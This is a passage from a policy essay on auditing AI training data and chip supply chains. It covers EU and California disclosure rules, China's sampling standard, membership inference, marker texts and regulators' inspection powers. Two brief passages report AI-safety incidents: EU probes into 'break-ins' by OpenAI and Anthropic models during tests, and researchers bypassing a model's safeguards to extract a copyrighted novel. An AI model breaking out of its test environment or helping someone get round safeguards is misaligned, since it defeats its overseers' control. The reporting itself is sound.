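OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It doesn't specify which of the archive's many editions OpenAI used. Where the form asks for a list of domains, OpenAI gives types of site, such as "legal and government resources". OpenAI answers a yes-or-no question about whether it has licensed data from rightsholders by adding a third box, "Other", and explaining that it enters into broad partnerships.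 The summary states that OpenAI trained the model on more than a billion images, but an illustrator couldn't use it to find out whether hers were included.

An auditor can check even a vague filing against other records. In one filing, OpenAI gives its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California disclosure puts the start of data collection at around 2018. One simple explanation may be that OpenAI gave the age of the oldest pages in one filing and the date it began collecting in the other, but a regulator could reasonably ask the company about the difference.

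The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. An evaluator goes through up to 242 questions, such as whether the company filled in a field and whether the answer is clear, and marks each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. The marks, weighted by the importance of each question, produce two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. In January 2026 the researchers found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

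Many more companies have filed since. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticized every provider for not naming the specific websites it crawled. By December, the lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. The lab had graded 64 summaries. The highest grades went mostly to small European and open-source developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got a C.

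The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, and nobody has checked whether the answers are true. The grades also depend on what the form requires. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness in the January study partly because the form requires very little information about licensed data. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out a similar weakness in the size bands. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, falls into the same top band for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

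### Enforcement and the xAI case

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as security. The office is also investigating whether the public summaries comply. It can demand corrections, but under the Commission's notice it cannot check whether a company used a particular work. An illustrator who wants that checked would have to go to court or to mediation.

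California's position is less certain. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and has no exemption for trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes. Enforcement would most likely come under the state's general unfair competition law, and the California Department of Justice has asked for money from that law's fund to police the disclosures.

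xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its main argument is that the First Amendment protects companies from having to speak about how they build their products. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like other disclosures that courts allow, and that xAI hasn't identified a single secret it would have to publish.

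A federal judge refused to block the law in March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The court's reasoning could still affect other laws. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that xAI's arguments would call into question transparency rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

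xAI has a point about vagueness. A "high-level summary" could mean one sentence or a hundred pages, and at the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. But the same vagueness undercuts the trade-secret argument, because xAI has so far been able to comply by naming broad groups such as public internet data.

### Sampling the data

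China has gone further than either by setting a numerical test for the data itself. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and grew out of a 2024 technical standard that companies already used for their filings. Under these rules, a company must draw at least 4,000 items at random from all its training data and have people review each one. An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which range from political subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 96 percent of the items must pass. The company must also check at least 10 percent of the data with software, such as keyword filters, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

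Each source is also checked earlier, and the company shouldn't use a website if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. The company can run all these tests itself or hire someone to run them, so the result is an attestation unless the authorities draw their own sample.

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to judge the overall quality of a dataset. The company passes if no more than 160 of them fail. If 5 percent of the whole dataset is unacceptable, about 200 sampled items will fail, and the company has almost no chance of passing. If 3 percent is unacceptable, about 120 will fail, and the company will almost certainly pass.

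The same sample can't show that something rare is absent. By the formula for missing chips, a sample of 4,000 items with no violations rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only violation rates above 3 ÷ 4,000, or 0.075 percent. In a dataset of 5.85 billion images, that rate would amount to about 4.4 million violating images.

LAION-5B is a dataset of that size. It is a public list of image links and captions, and developers used it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material. That is about one in 1.8 million. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 would include at least one is

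1 − (1 − 3,226 / 5,850,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.2%

An auditor would need to look at about 5.4 million images to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

Automated sampling would do better, but only if the auditor ignored the pass rate. A 10 percent sample of LAION-5B would be 585 million images and would include about 320 of the 3,226. But at a pass rate of 98 percent, the sample could contain 11.7 million failures and still pass. The Chinese rules include a separate instruction to filter out illegal content, which is more useful here. When possessing a single image is a crime, the auditor needs to search the whole dataset and tolerate no failures.

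### Searching for known images

Thiel found the images by checking them against a list of hashes. Child-protection organisations keep these hashes for images that police or analysts have already identified. They are perceptual hashes, so unlike the hashes of model files, they stay almost the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture.

LAION had already scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, so Thiel used the scores to narrow billions of links down to the most suspicious. He sent those links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching service, which compared the images with known abuse material. This meant he didn't have to view or store the images himself, which would have been illegal. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then verified some of the matches, and Thiel also searched for images that closely resembled the matches. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the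 3,226 suspected images.

This worked because a computer can compare an image with a list in a fraction of a second, so it doesn't matter how rare the image is. But the method finds only images that are on the list. It misses new photographs, images nobody has reported and most images made by AI. It also misses pictures that have disappeared from the web since the developer downloaded them, because LAION-5B contains links, not the pictures themselves. Thiel's count is therefore a minimum, and it also leaves out images that LAION's safety scores wrongly marked as harmless.

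LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Anyone who had downloaded the old version could still use it.

For other kinds of content, such as home addresses or defamatory sentences, auditors often have no complete list to check against. Copyright is easier to check because a publisher can search the training data for passages that match its own archive. A regulator could also ask for the results of a developer's own checks. In its EU summary, OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" hash-matching, which leaves open whether it used hash-matching for GPT-6 Astra.

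### Inside OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the Times and the Daily News search its training data. OpenAI set up two virtual machines, which are isolated computers running as software on a larger one. The newspapers' team ran its searches there and couldn't take the data away.

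In a parallel case in California, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed to even tighter terms. The authors' representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and use a secured computer with no internet connection at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They couldn't bring phones or cameras into the room, and they could take notes but not copy any of the data.

The newspapers' lawyers told the court on 20 November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers had erased the team's programs and search results from one of the two machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or original file names. The lawyers wrote that without these, they couldn't use the recovered results to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles, and that a week of work was lost.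 They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

OpenAI disputed this account and denied that any files were lost. It said that a change the newspapers had requested to the machine's settings had removed the folder structure and some file names, and that the drive was only meant for temporary storage.

Whoever was right, the problem arose because the company under examination controlled the computer on which its opponents kept their evidence. A public auditor could avoid this by searching on the company's machines but copying the results, and a log of every search, to a system the company can't change. Recording match counts and file names would reveal very little of the data.

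Inspection still can't show that the company handed over everything, a problem that came up in a case against Meta in September 2026. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, among its training data. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". An auditor testing such a list would start with records outside it, such as the download logs, storage bills or internal messages of the people who collected the data.

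### Testing the finished model

If an auditor can't see the training data, membership inference may offer some evidence of whether the model trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on the text, which is usually a little lower if the model trained on it. But any model predicts a nursery rhyme easily and a list of random names badly, so a low loss is weak evidence without a comparison.

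A stronger test of whether a model was trained on a particular text compares it with reference models. The auditor trains many smaller models, half of them with the text and half without, and records each one's loss on that text. The auditor then checks which group's losses the suspect model's loss more closely resembles. This takes a lot of computing power, and the reference models must be similar to the suspect one.

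Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several simple methods on the open Pythia models, whose training data is public. Most did barely better than random guessing, even on a model with 12 billion weights. One reason is that developers use so much data that they train on most texts only once or a few times. Another is that texts overlap, so a news report outside the training data may share many sentences with one inside it.

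Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained reference models on a much larger scale than earlier researchers had. The stronger attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings, on models with up to a billion weights.

A test with an AUC of 0.7 gives poor evidence about any single text. If the scores for texts inside and outside the training data follow bell curves of the same width, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of the outside texts would catch only about 6 percent of the inside ones. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, of which 1,000 were in the training data. The test would correctly flag about 57 and wrongly flag about 90, so most of the flagged articles would not have been in the data.

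Training data is easier to detect when a test combines evidence from many texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) pooled several weak tests over whole collections and compared each collection with similar text that the developer had held out of training. This method correctly identified the training data in every part of the Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia, with no false positives. The result depended on having held-out text from the same sources that the model had certainly not seen.

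### Why a positive result can mislead

An outsider rarely has such a control group. Suppose the Times tested a model whose training ended in 2025 on Times articles from 2020 and 2026. The model would predict the older articles better. That might be because it had trained on them, or because its training data included other newspapers' coverage of the events of 2020 but no coverage of those of 2026.

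In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr took eight datasets that others had used to evaluate membership inference. They tried to separate the training texts from the other texts without using a model, by looking for clues such as dates and particular words. This approach beat the best published methods on all eight datasets, which showed that the high published scores had mostly reflected differences between the two groups of texts.

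*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that to show a positive result is unlikely to be chance, the accuser has to know how often the test would flag the text if the model had never trained on it. Measuring that rate directly requires retraining the model without the text, which would cost many millions of dollars for a frontier model. Courts and regulators should therefore treat a positive result as grounds for inspecting the data, much as chips that don't respond are grounds for a site visit.

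Getting a model to reproduce a long text is much better proof that it was trained on that text, because nobody would expect a model to produce thousands of words of a novel by chance. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed and colleagues, January 2026) tested four commercial models on the first Harry Potter novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 percent of the book nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77 percent and Grok 3 reproduced 70 percent without this step. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 percent.

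GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so the 4 percent doesn't show that OpenAI used less of the book. Extraction also works best for famous texts that appear many times in the data. A local reporter's article that appeared once would probably leave no passage long enough to extract. Reproducing a book also doesn't show where the developer got it. The copy could have come from a pirate library, a licensed edition or fans' web pages.

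### Planting marker texts

Publishers can create a sound control group in advance. A publisher generates 1,000 random sentences of the same kind, picks one at random and hides it on its website. It keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer didn't train the model on the website or a copy of it, the planted sentence has the same one in 1,000 chance as any other of having the lowest loss. If the planted sentence has the lowest loss, the publisher has strong evidence that the developer used the site or a copy of it.

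The difficulty is getting the model to memorize the planted sentence. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted markers in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They couldn't detect medium-length markers that appeared 100 times, but detected longer ones that appeared 1,000 times with an AUC of 0.75. Larger models memorize more. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia studied random strings that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

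Developers routinely remove repeated text from their data, which would unintentionally remove many markers. A publisher can avoid this by varying the wording, but that weakens the signal. The method also needs the probabilities the model gives to each word, which companies with closed models often don't reveal, although a regulator could demand them. And markers cover only what a publisher puts online from now on, so they couldn't show whether a model was trained on articles the Times published before 2023.

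A regulator could plant markers across many websites whose owners have opted out of AI training, then test every new model for the markers. A single detection would show that some opted-out text had reached the developer, and inspectors could ask how it got there.

### Deleted, licensed and personal data

Some training data can no longer be audited because it has been deleted. OpenAI told a court that it had deleted two collections, "books1" and "books2", which it used to train GPT-3. The Authors Guild believes they contained more than 100,000 published books. Legal settlements can also require deletion. When Anthropic settled a case with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. Authors understandably want such files destroyed, but nobody can then search them for other people's work. A developer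 could keep a hash of every item it trained on, as in the proof-of-training-data scheme. An auditor could then test whether the data had included an exact copy of a known file, but the test would miss a copy that differed by even a comma.

Licensed data gets the least scrutiny under the EU form because the Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. A newspaper that sells its archive does know, but a photographer whose agency licenses a million pictures at once may never learn that hers were among them. The form only requires the AI company to tick "yes" and state that the data included images.

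Personal data complicates every method of auditing training data. An inspector who copies a sample of web pages or chat logs also copies people's names, health problems and family quarrels, and becomes responsible for protecting them. Membership inference can itself invade privacy. Anyone who learns that a model trained on a person's record from an HIV clinic also learns that the person was a patient there. Auditors can reduce the risk by searching on the developer's own machines and taking away only counts of what they find. Disclosure offers little help to the people whose data may have been used. In its GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI states that it used data from services such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, but users can't tell from this whether the model trained on a particular conversation.

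### Synthetic data and trade secrets

Synthetic data can be influenced by a work without containing its text. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-5.5 had learned from a journalist's investigation and then explained the findings in new words, GPT-6 Astra could train on that explanation, and a search of the synthetic data for the journalist's sentences would find nothing.

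An auditor would also have to trace the earlier models' data, but would soon find gaps in the documentation. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6, but none for the Sol and Terra versions. Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until 2027. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" that it doesn't name. On the form, developers are asked for a general description of such models' own training data only where it is known and rightsholders may need it, and OpenAI gives none.

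Developers' strongest objection is that their choice of data is one of the few things competitors can't easily copy. Anyone can read about the design of a model, but a list of the best sources and their proportions would save a rival months of experiments. xAI argues that even a partial list could tip off competitors. The Commission partly accepts this, and its form doesn't ask for the exact mix. But the names of crawled websites are less secret than the mix, because site owners can often see a company's crawler in their server logs.

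Much of the conflict over disclosing training data comes from making the disclosure public. A regulator could inspect a company's full list of training data in confidence and publish only whether the company's summary was accurate. That would keep the list secret and expose false summaries. An illustrator still wouldn't learn whether her drawings were on the list unless the regulator also had the power to search for them and tell her.

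## Who would do the auditing: legal powers, staff, cost and secrecy

A regulator needs legal power to search a developer's training data or count a company's chips. No regulator has these powers over the whole supply chain. The European Commission's powers are strongest over models, and those of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are strongest over exported chips. Chinese officials can question companies about their training data.

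### What the European Commission can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that the Commission's AI Office can use in sequence. The office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can demand changes and, in the extreme case, make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, a maximum that would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

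In July, the European Commission set out the details of evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. They can demand the same access as the developer's employees, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. In urgent cases, if the Commission has initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

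These powers suit an audit of a model much better than an audit of hardware. The regulation doesn't mention searching offices or counting chips. An official who suspected that a developer had understated its training compute could demand the logs, but would then have to judge whether they were genuine.

### The dispute over testing

The Commission is already using these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their models during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it was still assessing the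 companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company uses a model internally, even if the company hasn't released it.

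The outcome may depend on whether the developer had already released the model. The exemption is a weak defence for a model already on sale in the EU, but for an unreleased model the Commission would have to show that the company's duties had already begun. This matters for supply-chain audits because developers do most of their training before release. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office may have to audit training runs afterwards, using whatever records the developer kept.

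The exemption could also be too narrow for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish their work on GitHub or Hugging Face may have the same duties as Google or Meta but lack the time, money or expertise to meet them.

Enforcement may also provoke political retaliation. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web.

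### American powers

BIS's power comes mainly from export licences, because a company that needs one has to accept its conditions. In January 2026, BIS began deciding case by case whether to license exports of certain AI chips to China, instead of presuming it would refuse, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Approvals come with strict conditions, which can include audits. An American company buying chips for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, so BIS can't use licence conditions to inspect it.

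The federal government has used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require information from American AI developers. The Act lets the president collect information for national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Act that made developers of powerful models report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. The Commerce Department was enforcing the requirement by late January 2024. It ended a year later, when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

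Another president could bring the reports back without a new AI law, as long as the Defense Production Act was in force (Congress's 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025). Commerce has mostly used the Act for one-off surveys of an industry, and last surveyed AI in 1994. In a new survey, it could ask every large American owner of AI chips for an inventory, which would supply the first entries in a chip register. But the inventory would soon be out of date, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that continuous reporting is unusual under the Act.

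Some states have added their own duties. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both laws rely mainly on developers' own reports, and neither sets up routine inspections of data centres.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill in Congress, would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Enforcing the pause would require far more checking of training runs than any federal agency does now.

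### Chinese powers

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the lead regulator of AI services offered to the public. Article 19 of the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI lets it and other authorities inspect a service. The provider must then explain the source, size and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors technical help. California's data law gives officials no comparable right to inspect.

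China's Ministry of Commerce enforces export controls. Under the 2020 Export Control Law, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seize goods. The police can separately inspect internet companies' network security. The laws don't show how often officials use these powers or how thoroughly they check the information they obtain.

### Whether BIS has enough inspectors

In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the agency's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked to more than double the number of enforcement positions. Torres (2026) gives the agency's total budget in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

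| | Now | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House committee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three settlements Kessler highlighted, worth $383 million together, involved chipmaking equipment, design software, and microelectronics and car software. Smugglers' shell companies are much harder to fine, so agents judged by the fines they brought in would have little reason to pursue smugglers.

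BIS calls its inspections abroad end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) counted 2,988 of them in the two years to September 2023, or about 1,500 a year for all products. A second report from the same office, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found that in fiscal 2024 BIS approved 174 checks on goods that had already arrived in China and Hong Kong, or about one for every 10,000 of the 1.79 million exports there.

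BIS reasonably objects to such comparisons because most American exports aren't sensitive. We can learn little about AI chips from a ratio that includes soybeans and car parts. A better benchmark is the number of inspections the chips would need. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald's proposal for IAPS, estimates about 70 a month for every million chips. If three million American AI chips were in use abroad, they would need about 2,500 inspections a year, well above BIS's current total for all products.

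The extra staff could nearly close that gap. BIS now does about 60 checks a year for each official overseas, although visiting agents do some of them. At the same rate, 65 officials could do 3,900 checks, and the additional 2,400 checks would almost cover three million chips if BIS used them for nothing else. The officials would also have to be in the right places. Grunewald reports that one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Avellar doubts that even $450 million would fully close BIS's resource gap.

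The EU's AI Office has similar problems. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Paying private auditors

Grunewald proposes leaving most chip inspections to private companies. An importer would choose and pay an auditor accredited by BIS, perhaps a large accounting firm or an inspection company such as SGS. The auditor would inspect data centres at random and report any sign of diversion to BIS. BIS could require an audit before granting a licence, or let audited buyers import chips without a licence.

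BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise any auditor that didn't carry it out. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that this would take six to 14 full-time staff at BIS. Private auditing would grow with the market, since each new buyer would pay for its own inspections.

The cost would be small compared with the price of the chips. Grunewald puts it at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of their purchase value. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which may be too low for a trip to another country. But even at $10,000 each, the annual cost would be less than 0.02 percent of the chips' value.

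For that money, auditors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This figure assumes that they visit sites with more chips more often. A chip picked at random is probably in a large data centre, which would get frequent visits, whereas a smuggler's front company might have a small site that auditors rarely see. BIS could require extra visits to new or little-known buyers, though this would raise the cost. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) similarly argues that easy, scripted audits of every distributor will hardly reduce diversion if a few bad actors are responsible for most of it.

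The scheme's main weakness is that the importer chooses the auditor. An auditor that reports many problems may lose business to a more lenient competitor. BIS's penalties would only partly prevent lenient audits, because an auditor could make every visit in its plan, ask few questions and report nothing. BIS could repeat a small share of the inspections and penalise auditors whose reports didn't match its own findings. Penalising auditors for every diversion they missed would be unfair, since an honest auditor's sample can miss one by chance.

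BIS could also assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally choose and pay the firms that measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The EU already appoints its own experts for model evaluations. The Commission must consider their ownership ties and any contracts with developers in the previous 12 months, and developers can object to its choice.

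Without an official scheme, auditing depends on the chip companies. According to Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025), a Senate inquiry found that some of the largest manufacturers don't audit every distributor's export controls each year, and that others do no routine audits of this kind. Many manufacturers ask distributors for letters promising to prevent diversion, but Carlson and Huneke point out that these letters are only as reliable as the distributors that sign them.

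### Conflict minerals and defence suppliers

American rules on conflict minerals are a discouraging precedent for audits that rely on asking suppliers. Companies listed in the United States have to report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where mining has funded armed groups. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a sample of the first reports, from 2014. Almost all the companies had asked where their minerals came from, but 67 percent couldn't determine whether the region was the source. None could establish whether the minerals had funded armed groups. In 2024, GAO concluded that the rule had not improved peace and security in the Congo.

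Chips should be easier to trace than minerals, because a smelter mixes ore from many mines while each chip remains a separate item. A register would track each chip forward through the supply chain, so the last buyer would not have to trace it backwards. Training data is more like minerals. A developer may download a dataset that someone else assembled from other datasets, and it can be hard to establish where each text came from.

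The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, CMMC, shows how a shortage of auditors can hold up a scheme. Many defence suppliers that handle sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years. The Pentagon's 2024 rule estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need one, but fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do them at the end of 2025. Even with 100 firms, each would have to complete about 255 a year, or roughly five a week. The Pentagon is introducing the requirement in stages, partly to give assessors time to train.

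At Grunewald's rate, auditing ten million chips would take 8,400 inspections a year, about a third as many as CMMC. Counting servers also takes less expertise than assessing a company's security, although inspectors would need training to recognise a replica. BIS could also copy CMMC's rule that assessors may not certify a company they have helped to prepare within the past three years.

### Auditing the regulator

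GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general check whether BIS is doing its job. GAO reports that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term plan for how many people it needs.

The inspector general examined the records of 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years and found 99 still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and its managers learned this only from the audit. In some other cases, staff had not added companies with unsatisfactory results to a watch list, so those companies could have applied for new licences without extra scrutiny. BIS added the companies to the list or opened investigations after the auditors found the gaps.

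The audit on exports to Russia and Belarus also found that BIS's staff had no consistent way of choosing what to inspect. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years. None carried out risk assessments, and they searched millions of records largely by hand. BIS replied that nearly 20 percent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus had "unfavorable outcomes", which it took as evidence that the checks worked. But of the 676 checks, inspectors rated only 38, or 6 percent, unfavourable. Another 94 were unverified, meaning the inspectors couldn't complete them, for example because they couldn't find the company.

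BIS refused one recommendation, to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that a target would push staff to meet a number instead of doing thorough reviews. That is a real risk, but BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. Without an estimate of how many checks BIS needs to do, Congress can't tell whether 65 overseas officials would be too few or too many.

### What to publish and what to protect

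The inspector general's China report is a useful model for publishing audits. At BIS's request, the office removed the descriptions of the goods behind the 23 missed checks, but left in their number and total value of $1.75 million. Readers can judge BIS's management without learning which goods it failed to check. A 2025 law also requires BIS to report on its end-use checks to congressional committees every year, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains, so the committees can examine more detail than the public sees.

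A regulator could similarly publish the number of chips in each country, the number it inspected, how it chose them and how many were missing. It would keep serial numbers, addresses and customers' names secret, and tell only the inspectors the dates of future visits. But if one company owns nearly all the AI chips in a small country, the national total would reveal roughly how many that company has. Statistical offices deal with this problem by combining or withholding such figures.

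Companies have an incentive to call everything secret. In EU proceedings, the Commission can make them justify each claim and supply a version that others can read. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. A company facing a fine can ask to see the evidence against it, but only named outside lawyers and experts can read other companies' unredacted documents. The Commission's evaluators must keep what they learn secret. They can include members of its scientific panel, who sign confidentiality declarations.

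A complete chip register would be a target. Thieves could use it to find servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and an enemy could use it to choose data centres to bomb or sabotage. A foreign intelligence service could work out how much compute each AI company had. Smugglers could look up genuine serial numbers and put them on replica servers.

Simply replacing the serial numbers with hashes wouldn't solve this. If serial numbers had 13 digits, a computer that could hash 10 billion a second would try all 10 trillion possibilities in about 17 minutes. The regulator could add a secret key to the calculation, so that a thief who stole only the hashes couldn't test guesses. It could also store owners and locations in separate databases, log every search, and limit how many records an official can open, since an inspector visiting one data centre needs only the list for that building.

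### Searches and free speech

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of a violation if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan. Random sampling would fit this rule well, because the regulator could show a judge how it selected the data centre.

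Demanding records on the spot is riskier. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the request first. A law that gave officials instant access to a cloud company's customer records could fail for the same reason. BIS can avoid much of this problem by making buyers accept inspections as a licence condition, but its officers abroad also need the host country's cooperation.

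Restricting the publication of code is legally harder than examining it. US export rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain and pass on, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether the amendment also protects model weights. Weights run on a computer as code does, but programmers can't exchange ideas by reading them.

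The First Amendment also limits what the government can make companies publish about themselves. In 2015, another appeals court found that the conflict-minerals rule violated it by making companies state that certain products had not been found to be "conflict free". The court left the rest of the reporting duty in place. A law requiring chip owners to report serial numbers and addresses confidentially would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring them to label their own data centres "unverified". A law that made developers wait for official approval before publishing code would be the hardest to defend, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance.

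## Audits between rival states

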